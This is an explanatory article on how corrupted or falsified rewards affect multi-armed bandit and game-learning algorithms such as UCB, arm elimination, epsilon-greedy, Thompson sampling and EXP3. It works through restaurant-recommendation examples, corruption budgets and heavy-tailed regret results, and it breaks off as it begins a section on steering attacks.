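# Why corrupted feedback hurts some bandit and game-learning algorithms far more than others

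## Bandit learning, corrupted rewards and equilibrium: the background

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner selects one of K actions, called arms, in each of T rounds. It receives a numerical reward for that arm but does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. The name comes from the image of a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Thompson first studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, and Robbins gave it its standard form in 1952, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi recount in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) lists more recent uses, including picking a headline for each visitor to a news site, picking a price for each customer of a shop, and tuning a search engine's results.

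A bandit learner learns only from the rewards it observes, and other people sometimes have reasons to falsify them. A small number of false rewards barely harms some bandit algorithms but makes others settle permanently on an inferior arm.

### Regret and its two benchmarks

Take a website that recommends one of two restaurants to each visitor and afterwards receives a score between 0 and 1. Restaurant A scores 0.6 on average and restaurant B scores 0.5, but the site does not know this. The gap of an arm is the difference between the best arm's mean reward and its own, so B has a gap of 0.1. Regret is the reward that the learner loses over T rounds compared with always playing the best arm:

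$$R_T = \sum_a \Delta_a N_a,$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap of arm a and $N_a$ counts how often the learner pulled it. Sending 950 visitors to B costs the site 95 points.

(Strictly, this is what the literature calls pseudo-regret. It charges every pull at the arm's mean and so leaves out luck. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer it for random rewards because chance alone moves the realised totals by something like $\sqrt{T}$, which would swamp the much smaller quantities of interest.)

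Some regret is unavoidable, because the site has to try B to find out that it is worse. The amount depends on how the rewards are generated. If each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, good algorithms achieve regret that grows like log T. After n pulls, an arm's average reward lies within about $\sqrt{\log T/n}$ of its true mean, with high probability. The learner can tell A from B once that margin falls below the gap $\Delta$, which takes about $\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls of B. Each of those pulls adds $\Delta$ to the regret, for a total of about $\log T/\Delta$. Lai and Robbins proved a matching asymptotic lower bound, according to the bibliographic notes of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023).

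The other standard setting has no fixed reward distributions. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it as a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout in every round, perhaps after watching how the gambler has played so far. The learner is compared with the single arm that turns out best in hindsight, and the benchmark is regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Random rewards can also lead to regret of this order if the gaps are tiny. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, cite the usual hard case, with gaps of $\sqrt{K/T}$. There, T rounds are barely enough to identify the best arm, and a learner that never identifies it loses $\sqrt{K/T}$ in each round, or $\sqrt{KT}$ in all.

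For the two restaurants and a million visitors, $\log T/\Delta$ is about 138 and $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 1,414, while sending everyone to B gives a regret of 100,000. The first two figures leave out significant constants. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's bound for the UCB algorithm, described next, is more than 550 here. As T grows, average regret per round shrinks if total regret is logarithmic or square-root in T, but stays constant if total regret is proportional to T.

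### Five standard algorithms

The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest sum. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bonus is $\sqrt{\alpha \ln t / (2n)}$, where $t$ is the current round, $n$ is the number of times the arm has been pulled, and $\alpha$ is a constant greater than 2. The bonus shrinks as the arm is pulled more and grows very slowly while the arm is not pulled.

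Arm elimination (also called "active arm elimination" or "successive elimination") plays the surviving arms in rotation. It permanently drops an arm once that arm's average reward falls below another's by more than the sum of their margins of error.

Epsilon-greedy usually plays the arm with the best average reward so far, but with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. This is one of the simplest ways to explore, though wasteful. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives epsilon-greedy's regret as order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for UCB.

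Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 work on clinical trials, maintains a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward. In each round it draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so its draw is still sometimes the highest.

UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling each use only two numbers per arm, the average observed reward and the number of pulls. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021) call such algorithms mean-based in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*.

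EXP3, an algorithm from the adversarial setting, picks arms at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with each arm's estimated total reward. It estimates rewards by importance weighting. It divides each observed reward by the probability of choosing that arm, and records zero for the arms it did not choose. Suppose arm A's reward is always 0.6 and the algorithm plays A with probability 0.1. It then records 6 for A in about one round out of ten and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.6. The estimate is correct on average but varies widely from round to round.

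### How an adversary corrupts the rewards

A review site fits neither of the two standard settings well. Most diners are honest, and their scores behave like random draws, but some reviews are fake. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, proposed a model for this middle ground. One of their motivating examples is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly runs searches that bring up an advert but never clicks on it. The advert's measured click rate drops, so the platform shows a competitor's advert instead. A rival's fake reviews hurt a restaurant in the same way. The disturbance need not be malicious. In their other restaurant example, building work next door makes a good restaurant worse for a while.

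In their model every round runs as follows.

1. The learner settles on a probability for each arm.
2. The environment draws an honest reward for every arm.
3. The adversary, who knows those probabilities, the honest rewards and the whole history, replaces the rewards with any others between 0 and 1.
4. The learner draws an arm and observes that arm's altered reward, and nothing else.

This adversary is weak, in the sense that it must fix its changes before the learner draws an arm. A strong adversary moves last. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, write out that version: the learner pulls an arm, the arm produces its reward, the adversary sees both, and only then does the adversary choose the number that the learner will observe. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, showed how to steer epsilon-greedy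 and UCB by manipulating rewards at a cost that grows only logarithmically, and their work became the usual example of the strong adversary. (The names vary from paper to paper. Wang and colleagues call the weak adversary "medium" and keep "weak" for one that pays no attention to what the learner does.)

The order of moves matters only if the learner randomises. Xu and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can work out its next arm. The weak adversary is therefore as well informed as the strong one against plain UCB or arm elimination, but it has to guess the next arm against EXP3, which chooses at random.

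### Three ways to count the damage

Any theorem about corruption needs a budget C, the total amount by which the adversary changes the rewards. Researchers measure C in at least three ways, and assuming the wrong one makes a result easy to misread.

Lykouris and colleagues add up the largest change to any arm in each round, whether or not the learner pulled that arm. Gupta and colleagues do the same. Wang and colleagues include only changes to the arm the learner chose. Xu and colleagues count the rounds in which the adversary changed anything, however slightly. *On the Robustness of Epoch-Greedy in Multi-Agent Contextual Bandit Mechanisms* (2023) counts the rounds with falsified clicks. Castiglioni and Stradi (2026) also count corrupted rounds in *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing*, where the learner is a seller who posts prices and sees only whether each customer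 bought.

Here is one attack measured under all three conventions. Suppose restaurant A's honest scores are never below 0.2, and an attacker subtracts 0.2 from A's score in each of 1,000 rounds. A now appears to average 0.4, which is below B's average. The misled site sends 50 visitors to A and 950 to B. The right-hand column gives the amount of corruption for a strong adversary, who can show the site the same scores by changing only the 50 rounds in which the site chose A.

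| Way of counting | Budget per round | Weak adversary | Strong adversary, same observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted rounds | 1 if any reward changed, otherwise 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Largest change over all arms | $\max_a \lvert c_t(a) \rvert$ | 200 | 10 |
| Change to the chosen arm only | $\lvert c_t(a_t) \rvert$ | 10 | 10 |

($c_t(a)$ is the change to arm a's reward in round t, and $a_t$ is the arm the learner chose.)

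The site's regret is 95 in every cell of that table. This is less than half of a budget of 200, which makes the site look like a fairly robust learner, but it is nine and a half times a budget of 10. Both comparisons are correct, but a statement such as "regret grows by at most C" means different things depending on which budget C refers to.

The counts differ most when the learner seldom pulls the arm under attack, which is what a successful attack brings about. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an adversary who corrupts the best arm's reward whenever the learner pulls it. A strong adversary may need total corruption only on the order of log T, since the learner soon stops pulling that arm. A weak adversary does not know when the learner will pull the arm, so it has to corrupt the reward in all T rounds, and the total is on the order of T. The number of corrupted rounds equals the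 sum of the largest changes when every alteration has size 1. This would happen if diners left only a like or a dislike, and it happens with the sale-or-no-sale feedback of Castiglioni and Stradi.

Two adversaries and three measures of corruption give six combinations, but Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) showed in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that some of them are equivalent. Anything a strong adversary does after the draw could be written beforehand as a plan, such as subtracting 0.2 if the site picks A and doing nothing if it picks B. A strong adversary is therefore equivalent to one that plans ahead and whose budget counts only the change planned for the arm the learner chooses, which is the chosen-arm count. A weak adversary is equivalent to one that plans ahead and whose budget counts the largest change in the plan. So "strong adversary" and "chosen-arm budget" can be treated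 as a single assumption, as can "weak adversary" and "largest-change budget". The equivalence doesn't cover counting corrupted rounds, though with rewards between 0 and 1 that count can never be smaller than either of the others.

In another variant, used in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), the adversary changes an arm's expected reward rather than the individual draw. The paper argues that this can make the adversary more powerful for the same budget C. Papers also differ on whether the learner knows C. An algorithm that doesn't need to know C is called corruption-agnostic. Assuming C is unknown is more realistic for a review site, since rivals don't disclose how many fake reviews they have posted.

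### True rewards or corrupted ones

When rewards are corrupted, regret can be measured with either the corrupted or the uncorrupted rewards. Lykouris and colleagues use the corrupted rewards. Gupta and colleagues use the arms' true means, and Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, likewise use uncorrupted rewards. If the budget C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward, corruption shifts the total reward of any fixed arm, and of the learner, by at most C each. The two kinds of regret therefore differ by at most 2C, so the choice hardly matters when C is small.

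When the corruption budget is large, it matters a great deal whether regret is measured on true or corrupted rewards, as an example from Gupta and colleagues shows. One arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards on heads, which uses a budget of about C. Both arms now appear to pay 1 half the time, so the learner can only guess which is better. For any learner, in at least one of the two ways of labelling the arms, it will pull the worthless arm in at least half of those rounds on average, giving a regret of at least C on true rewards. On corrupted rewards it has almost no regret, because both arms paid the same on average.

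EXP3 can do badly on the true rewards even though its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ at any level of corruption, because that regret is measured on the corrupted rewards. In the swapping example, as Gupta and colleagues explain, the algorithm's gains on falsified rounds cancel its losses on honest ones.

Gupta and colleagues argue that true rewards are the right measure for click fraud and fake reviews. They seem clearly right about those cases, since a fake five-star review doesn't make the dinner any better. The building site next door is different, because diners who went there during the works really did have a worse evening, and it was right for a recommender to steer them elsewhere. From here on, regret means regret on true rewards unless stated otherwise.

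### What makes an algorithm vulnerable

Xu and colleagues call a bandit algorithm vulnerable if, on some problem, an adversary can force regret proportional to T with a budget of o(T), meaning a vanishing share of the rounds. They count corrupted rounds and assume a weak adversary, but the idea carries over to the other conventions. Suppose the attacker of restaurant A may corrupt $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, which is 1 round in 100 when T is 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 when T is a million. If the site still sends nearly everyone to B, it loses 0.1 on each of them, however rare the fakes become. UCB is vulnerable in this sense, and a few corrupted early rounds can be enough.

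The definition is worst-case, so one bad problem is enough to make an algorithm vulnerable, though it may do well on many others. The definition also concerns growth with T, so a simulation at one value of T can illustrate vulnerability but cannot prove it or rule it out.

### From one learner to two firms

So far, the environment has drawn the uncorrupted rewards without reacting to any player. In a game, each player's reward depends on what the others do. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that playing an unknown game repeatedly, while seeing only one's own payoff, is exactly the adversarial bandit problem with an adversary that reacts to the player's past moves. Baños studied that game in 1968, well before anyone described it as a bandit problem.

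The standard notion of a stable outcome in a game is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. This resembles having no regret, because no fixed alternative would have given a player a higher reward if the others had not reacted.

A small example with continuous actions is a market with two firms. Firm 1 produces a quantity $x_1$ and firm 2 a quantity $x_2$, production is free, and the price is $1 - x_1 - x_2$, so that more output from either firm lowers the price for both. Firm i earns

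$$u_i = x_i(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

For a given $x_2$, firm 1's profit is highest where its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is zero: $1 - 2x_1 - x_2 = 0$, or $x_1 = (1 - x_2)/2$. (The second derivative is −2, so this is a maximum.) By symmetry, firm 2's condition is $1 - x_1 - 2x_2 = 0$. Subtracting one condition from the other gives $x_1 = x_2$, and substituting this into either one gives $3x_1 = 1$, so the only equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3). The price there is 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9.

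A firm that departs from the equilibrium on its own earns less. If firm 1 raises its output to 1/2 while firm 2 stays at 1/3, the price falls to 1/6 and firm 1 earns 1/12. Both firms would earn more than at the equilibrium, 1/8 each, if they both produced 1/4. But firm 1 could then raise its output to 3/8 and earn 9/64, about 0.141, so that arrangement does not hold without an agreement.

This game is also strongly monotone. When both firms produce 1/2, each one's profit slopes downwards in its own output, so both want to cut back; when both produce 0.2, both want to expand. Suppose two pairs of outputs differ by $a$ for firm 1 and by $b$ for firm 2. Multiplying the change in each firm's profit slope by its change in output and adding the two products gives $-(a^2 + b^2 + (a+b)^2)$, which is never above $-(a^2 + b^2)$. A game with a bound of this kind is called strongly monotone, and it has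 a single Nash equilibrium, towards which the slopes point from everywhere.

When each firm learns how much to produce by trial and error, seeing only its own profit, falsifying firm 1's profit figures changes how much firm 1 produces. That changes the market price and therefore firm 2's profits. Firm 2 learns from those profits, so even if its own figures are accurate, corrupting firm 1's figures can shift the equilibrium that both firms reach.

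## Early corruption and algorithms that trust sample averages

If an algorithm judges arms by their average reward, an adversary can ruin its results by falsifying every arm's reward for a short time at the start and then stopping. The adversary does not have to see which arm the learner pulls.

### How arm elimination loses the best arm

Take the two restaurants again, A with a mean score of 0.6 and B with 0.5, and a site that expects T = 1,000,000 visitors. Suppose the site uses arm elimination with a margin of error of $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$ after n pulls. It drops a restaurant once the two averages differ by more than twice that margin, so an apparent gap of g leads to a decision after about

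$$n = \frac{4\ln T}{g^2}$$

pulls of each. On honest scores g is about 0.1, and the site needs some 5,500 pulls of each restaurant before it drops B. Now suppose an attacker reports 0 for A and 1 for B in every round from the start. The apparent gap is 1, and the site drops A after 56 pulls of each. It sends everyone from round 113 onwards to B and loses almost 100,000 points.

The square in the formula works in the attacker's favour. A fake gap ten times as large as the real one produces a decision a hundred times sooner, long before the site has collected enough honest scores to contradict it. In general the attack takes about 8 ln T rounds. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting the first O(log T) rounds is enough to make arm elimination discard the best arm, and that the algorithm cannot recover, because it never pulls a discarded arm again. (Wider margins of error are one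 remedy.)

This attacker is weak in the sense defined earlier. It falsifies both restaurants' scores in every corrupted round, so it doesn't need to know which one the site is about to try.

### Mean-based algorithms and the three-phase attack

UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling never rule an arm out for good, so each of them could in principle discover that an early average was wrong. Xu and colleagues showed that the discovery can come too late to matter. Their result covers every mean-based algorithm. Besides the reliance on averages and pull counts, their full definition has two conditions:

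1. Raising an arm's average, with everything else equal, never lowers the probability of pulling it.
2. If an arm does not have the highest average, further pulls that leave its average unchanged never raise that probability.

The last condition makes sense when the rewards are uncorrupted. An average of 0.3 over 500 visits is a better reason to avoid a restaurant than an average of 0.3 over five. But the pull count measures only how much random error remains in an average, and a fake score adds to the count just as a real one does. The attacker's fake scores also bias the average, and the algorithm's margin of error doesn't account for that bias, so the algorithm treats the biased average as more reliable as the fakes accumulate.

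The attack follows a timetable, and the attacker chooses a target arm that it wants the learner to prefer.

1. For $C_1$ rounds, every arm pays 0. All the arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps trying all of them, and the best arm collects a large number of zeros.
2. For $C_2$ rounds, the target arm pays 1 and every other arm still pays 0. The learner moves to the target, whose average rises.
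3. For the rest of the game the adversary does nothing.

The attacker can stop early because it makes all the arms look bad at the start. If it had attacked only the best arm, the learner would have switched to another arm after a few pulls, having recorded only a few fake scores. Xu and colleagues contrast this with attacks in which the attacker watches the learner's choices and leaves the target arm alone. Those attacks may have to continue for as long as the learner plays.

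To set $C_1$ and $C_2$, the attacker needs to know roughly the target arm's average reward. An attacker that doesn't know it can extend the opening phase and estimate it from the true rewards it is overwriting. Xu and colleagues prove that this increases the number of corrupted rounds by at most a constant factor.

### UCB and the restaurants, round by round

In this example, the site uses UCB with a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, the earlier formula with α = 4. An arm's index is its average plus its bonus. The attacker wants the site to prefer B.

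While both restaurants return 0, the one with fewer pulls has the higher index, so UCB alternates between them. After 200 rounds, each has 100 pulls and an average of 0. The attacker then makes B return 1. A single score of 1 raises B's average by about 0.01 and reduces its bonus by less than 0.002, so B's index rises and UCB keeps playing B. After 100 such rounds, B has 200 pulls and an average of 0.5, its true mean. The attacker then stops, having corrupted 300 rounds.

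From then on B's honest scores keep its average near 0.5. A's average stays at exactly 0, because the site isn't sending anyone there, and its index consists of the bonus alone, $\sqrt{2\ln t/100}$. This grows with t, but extremely slowly:

| Round | A's index | B's index |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.338 | 0.739 |
| 10,000 | 0.429 | 0.543 |
| 100,000 | 0.480 | 0.515 |
| 268,000 | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| 402,000 | 0.508 | 0.508 |

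A quick estimate sets A's bonus equal to B's average. Then $2\ln t/100 = 0.25$, so $\ln t = 12.5$ and t is about 268,000. This ignores B's own bonus, which by that time is only about 0.01. But t depends exponentially on the square of the index that A has to reach, so even 0.01 matters, and A actually stays hidden until about round 402,000. (That figure still treats B's average as exactly 0.5. Chance would move it by a few per cent.)

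When UCB tries A again, it recovers quickly. One uncorrupted score of 0.6 raises A's average by about 0.006 and lowers its bonus by about 0.0025, so A's index rises and UCB keeps choosing it. An unlucky score below about 0.25 would send the site back to B for a while longer. By the time UCB tries A again, the site has lost about 40,000 points. With uncorrupted scores, UCB would lose a few hundred over the whole million rounds.

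The attack corrupted 300 rounds. If the honest scores lie close to their averages, the largest changes in each round add up to about 180, and the changes to the chosen arm's score add up to about 160. All three figures are far smaller than 40,000.

With n fake zeros on A's record instead of 100, the quick estimate becomes $t = e^{n/8}$, so every eight more zeros keep A hidden 2.7 times as long. To hide A for all T rounds, the attacker needs about 8 ln T zeros, which is 111 for a million visitors. It has to corrupt about three times as many rounds, or 333, because B receives the same number of zeros and then an equal number of ones. UCB is vulnerable because its regret stays close to 0.1T as T grows, even though the 24 ln T corrupted rounds shrink toward zero as a share of the total.

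Without the scores of one, the attack's success would depend on chance. Both restaurants would finish the opening phase with 100 zeros, and the next few honest scores would determine which had the higher average, leading the algorithm to stop choosing the other.

Xu and colleagues analyse a version of UCB whose bonus is $\sqrt{\log T/n}$. This bonus doesn't grow over time, so an arm's index stays fixed while the arm isn't played. If an arm has received at least $\log T/\mu^2$ fake zeros, its index stays below the target arm's mean μ. Doing this to K arms takes $O(K\log T/\mu^2)$ corrupted rounds, and with probability at least 1 − 1/T UCB then plays the target arm in all but $O(K\log T/\mu^2)$ rounds. The attacker can therefore choose which arm the learner mostly plays, which is more than the definition of vulnerability requires. However, an arm with a mean reward close to zero makes a poor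 target, because its uncorrupted rewards would soon pull its average below the fixed indices of the other arms.

They also simulated the attack on two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8 over 50,000 rounds. The adversary returned zeros for 34 rounds and raised the inferior arm's rewards for another 66. By round 34 the better arm had returned 17 zeros, so its upper confidence bound was $\sqrt{\ln 50{,}000/17} \approx 0.798$, just under the inferior arm's mean of 0.8. UCB almost never pulled the better arm again, although the adversary had corrupted only 1 round in 500.

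### Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling

Epsilon-greedy is harder to corrupt because its random exploration keeps sampling the neglected arm, however low that arm's average falls. Suppose ε is 0.01. In a million rounds, the site explores 10,000 times and sends about 5,000 of those visitors to A, who report about 3,000 points. A's average stays below B's 0.5 only if the attacker has put more than about 1,000 zeros on A's record, since 3,000/(5,000 + 1,000) is exactly 0.5. The attack now needs roughly 3,000 corrupted rounds, nine times as many as for UCB but still only 0.3% of the total.

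In Xu and colleagues' bound, the number of corrupted rounds is of order $T\varepsilon/\mu + K$, up to logarithmic factors. The usual choice of ε makes $T\varepsilon$ about $T^{2/3}$, which is much more than log T but a vanishing share of T. The learner cannot protect itself by exploring at random in a fixed share of all rounds, because that gives linear regret even without an attacker.

Thompson sampling has a bound of the same order as UCB's, $O(K\log T/\mu^2)$, but a calculation suggests that fake feedback can mislead it more easily in practice. If diners can leave only a like or a dislike, the standard version describes each restaurant's unknown rate of likes by a Beta distribution. After n dislikes and no likes, the chance that a random draw from this distribution exceeds x is $(1-x)^{n+1}$. Twenty fake dislikes of A make the chance of a draw above 0.5 about one in two million, which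 is roughly how often the site will try A once B's distribution has narrowed around 0.5. A hundred fake dislikes, which keep UCB from trying A for 402,000 rounds, reduce the chance to about one in $10^{30}$.

### Why the result covers every mean-based algorithm

Xu and colleagues prove that every mean-based algorithm is vulnerable if its regret on uncorrupted rewards grows more slowly than T. The proof compares what the learner does in three two-armed problems.

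Arm A has an average reward of 1, and arm B has an average reward of 1/2. The adversary's whole attack targets B.

In the **delayed problem**, arm A always pays 0 and arm B always pays 1, but the adversary changes every reward to 0 for the first $C_1$ rounds. Until the attack ends, the learner sees the same rewards in this problem as in the attacked problem. A learner that fails to settle on B in the delayed problem has linear regret after a small amount of corruption, so it is already vulnerable. A learner that does settle on B must also do so in the attacked problem, which gives B the high average the adversary wants.

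In the honest problem, there is no adversary, arm A gives a reward of 1/8, and arm B gives a reward of 1/4. Since the algorithm has sublinear regret on honest rewards, it pulls A at most k times with probability at least one half, where k/T tends to 0 as the number of rounds T grows.

Suppose the adversary in the attacked problem has given A at least 7k zeros. Even if A's next k honest rewards are all 1, its average is at most k/(8k) = 1/8, while B's average remains above 1/4. A looks no better than it does in the honest problem and has more pulls, so the monotonicity conditions keep the algorithm from choosing it more often. The algorithm therefore pulls A fewer than k times after the attack, and because A is actually better by 1/2, its regret is proportional to T.

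The number k also explains why some algorithms take less corruption to mislead than others. It counts how often the learner returns to an arm that looks inferior, and the adversary needs a number of zeros proportional to it. Designers try to make k small because every visit to an inferior arm loses reward when the scores are uncorrupted, but a smaller k also makes the algorithm easier to mislead. UCB has a k of order log T and epsilon-greedy one of order $T^{2/3}$, so the adversary needs far fewer zeros against UCB when T is large.

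The theorem concerns expected regret, and it doesn't apply to EXP3, which isn't mean-based.

### The same failure without an attacker

UCB treats zeros the same way whether they are real or corrupted. If restaurant A happens to have a run of terrible evenings just after the site lists it, the site will neglect it for as long as if those zeros had been corrupted. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2023) worked out how likely this is.

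Fan and Glynn study algorithms that achieve the smallest possible expected regret, down to the constant. They call an algorithm optimized if it exactly matches Lai and Robbins's lower bound on how often a good algorithm must pull an inferior arm. For normally distributed rewards with variance σ² and a gap of Δ, the bound is about $2\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta^2$ pulls. Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB that adapts its bonus to the assumed type of reward, are both optimized. For normal rewards with variance 1, the KL-UCB bonus is the same $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ as in the restaurant example.

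Regret of order log T on average does not rule out an occasional disaster. Since regret is never negative, the chance that it exceeds some fixed fraction of T can be at most of order log T/T, or the average would be too high. Fan and Glynn prove that optimized algorithms come close to this ceiling. For a wide class of continuous reward distributions, including the normal and the uniform,

$$P(R_T > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

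for x anywhere between a small power of T and a constant fraction of T. (The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that tends to 1, so the formula leaves constants and slowly varying factors open.) The regret has the tail of a Cauchy distribution, a textbook example of a distribution too heavy-tailed to have a mean, cut off at a multiple of T. Within this class it happens on every problem and not just on specially chosen bad ones.

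A rough calculation shows where the 1/x comes from. Suppose the scores are normal with variance 1, so that they can fall below 0, and A's first n scores average z, which is below B's mean of 0.5. UCB neglects A for all T rounds if A's bonus is too small to close the distance, which requires $n = 2\ln T/(0.5-z)^2$. The chance of n honest scores from A averaging z or less is about $e^{-n(0.6-z)^2/2}$. Substituting for n gives

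$$T^{-\left(\frac{0.6-z}{0.5-z}\right)^2}.$$

For z = 0, the exponent is −1.44 and the number of scores required is 8 ln T, or 111 for a million visitors, the same as the number of zeros the attacker needed. About twelve scores averaging −1 would do the same damage and are more likely to occur by chance, with an exponent of −1.14. As z falls further, the exponent approaches −1, so bad luck is most likely to cause this failure through a short run of extremely low scores at the start.

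The opposite mistake, in which B looks better than it is, rarely causes large regret. The site keeps trying B, so B would need on the order of T misleadingly high scores, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with T. A needs only about log T bad scores because the site then stops trying it. Fan and Glynn confirm this asymmetry by showing that, in runs with large regret, the averages of the inferior arms are close to their true values and the estimate of the best arm is wrong. Attackers exploit the same asymmetry when they put their zeros on the arm that the learner will stop trying.

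The tail is thinner, though still a power of x, when rewards have a worst possible value that occurs with positive probability. If diners leave likes 60% of the time at A and 50% at B, a run of 20 dislikes at A is enough to make KL-UCB neglect it for a million rounds. The chance of that run is $0.4^{20}$, about one in 90 million, and the tail exponent is $-\ln 0.4/\ln 0.5$, or about −1.32. The closer the two restaurants' like rates are, the closer the exponent is to −1.

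Fan and Glynn's exact tail results for KL-UCB assume a family of reward distributions with a single unknown parameter. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to a relative of KL-UCB that assumes much less, for instance only that rewards lie in a known interval. Panda and Agrawal prove that its tail is no heavier than 1/x on the same logarithmic scale. When the possible rewards form a known finite list, as star ratings do, they find the exponent exactly. For each worse distribution that the best arm's honest ratings could resemble by chance, they compare how improbable the resemblance is with how strongly those ratings would then suggest that the arm is inferior. The smallest ratio of the first quantity to the second sets the exponent. The tail is still a power of x, even though the algorithm assumes nothing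 about how the ratings are distributed over the list. For general rewards in an interval, the known upper and lower bounds do not yet match, and Panda and Agrawal leave Thompson sampling to future work.

### Wrong assumptions about honest rewards

A failure with a probability near one in a million adds little to the average regret over a million rounds. The heavy tail becomes a practical problem when the rewards are a little noisier than the designer assumed. The bonus is based on the assumed variance σ², while the chance of a bad start depends on the true variance $\sigma_0^2$. For KL-UCB with normal rewards and two arms, Fan and Glynn show that the tail exponent changes from −1 to $-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$. Any underestimate of the variance makes the tail heavier than 1/x, so expected regret grows as a power of T.

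Dependence between successive rewards has a similar effect. Suppose that each reward is correlated with the one before it, with coefficient β, and that the algorithm has the right variance but assumes independent draws. Bad scores now tend to come in runs, and the tail is at least as heavy as one with exponent $-(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$. These are the results for an algorithm that assumes independent rewards with variance 1:

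| Actual rewards | Tail exponent | Expected regret grows at least about as fast as |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, variance 1 | −1 | log T |
| Independent, variance 1.5 | −0.67 | $T^{0.33}$ |
| Independent, variance 4 | −0.25 | $T^{0.75}$ |
| Variance 1, β = 0.5 | −0.33 or heavier | $T^{0.67}$ |

Fan and Glynn's simulations, with a gap of 0.1 between the arms, approach these exponents. Fan and Glynn also work out a case in which the better arm earns likes 80% of the time and the other arm 70%. If successive ratings are independent, the exponent is −1.34. If the better arm earns a like 85% of the time after a like but only 60% of the time after a dislike, the exponent becomes −0.76, although the arm's overall rate of likes is still 80%.

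The model of dependence somewhat overstates how long a bad spell would last at a real restaurant. It assumes that an arm's rewards change only when the learner pulls that arm, so the bad spell can't end until the site recommends the restaurant again. In reality, building work next door ends whether or not anyone is eating there. But UCB could still recommend the restaurant too rarely long after the work ends, because its average includes only the visits that took place.

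### What more exploration buys

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to run KL-UCB as if the rewards were noisier than expected. For normal rewards, this means multiplying the assumed variance by 1 + b for some b > 0. The tail exponent becomes −(1 + b), and expected regret remains logarithmic if the true variance is at most 1 + b times the originally assumed variance, but the learner pulls inferior arms 1 + b times as often. They prove that no algorithm can thin the tail this much on every problem in the class with fewer pulls of inferior arms.

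The same remedy helps with dependent rewards. For ratings that follow a simple Markov chain, like the likes and dislikes above, a large enough b provably restores logarithmic regret. Fan and Glynn have no such proof for normal rewards with correlated noise, but in their simulations a suitable b brought the exponent back to about −1.1.

Misspecification is still different from corruption. In a misspecified problem no reward has been altered, so the corruption budget C is zero and each arm's average still tends to its true mean. The designer has made a wrong assumption about the spread or independence of the rewards. Bad starts happen by chance, so most runs may go well while a minority go badly enough to make average performance poor. An attacker decides when the bad scores arrive and can make nearly every run fail. Corruption also shifts the arms' averages, and estimating the variance correctly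 doesn't undo that.

Extra exploration helps much more against bad luck than against an attacker. With b = 1, the probability of a disastrous honest run falls from around 1/T to around 1/T². The attacker only has to double its fake zeros, from 111 to 222 for a million visitors, and the number it needs is still proportional to log T.

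## Steering a learner whose choices the attacker can see

The three-phase attack has to falsify every arm's reward because the attacker doesn't know which arm the learner will pull. A strong adversary sees the learner's choice before deciding whether to change the reward, so it can leave most rounds alone. It usually tries to make the learner pull one target arm in all but a vanishing share of the rounds.

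### The steering argument

Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward. It leaves the target's rewards unchanged. Suppose the attacker wants the site to recommend B, which averages 0.5, over A, which averages 0.6. Each time the site sends a visitor to A, the attacker subtracts 0.2 from the score. (As before, A's uncorrupted scores never fall below 0.2.) The site then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.5. A good algorithm settles on B and tries A only as often as it needs to confirm that A is worse.

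The attacker pays only when the learner pulls a non-target arm. If $s_i$ is the amount it subtracts from arm i and $N_i$ is the number of pulls of that arm, the total cost is

$$C = \sum_{i \neq \text{target}} s_i N_i.$$

To make every other arm look worse than the target by at least g, the attacker sets $s_i = \mu_i - \mu_{\text{target}} + g$, or zero if the arm is already that far below. Subtracting a constant leaves each arm's rewards as independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the algorithm's usual regret guarantee still holds, with the target as the best arm. If that guarantee is $c\log T$, the pulls of all the other arms together number at most $c\log T/g$ on average, and therefore

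$$C \le \frac{\max_i s_i}{g}\, c\log T.$$

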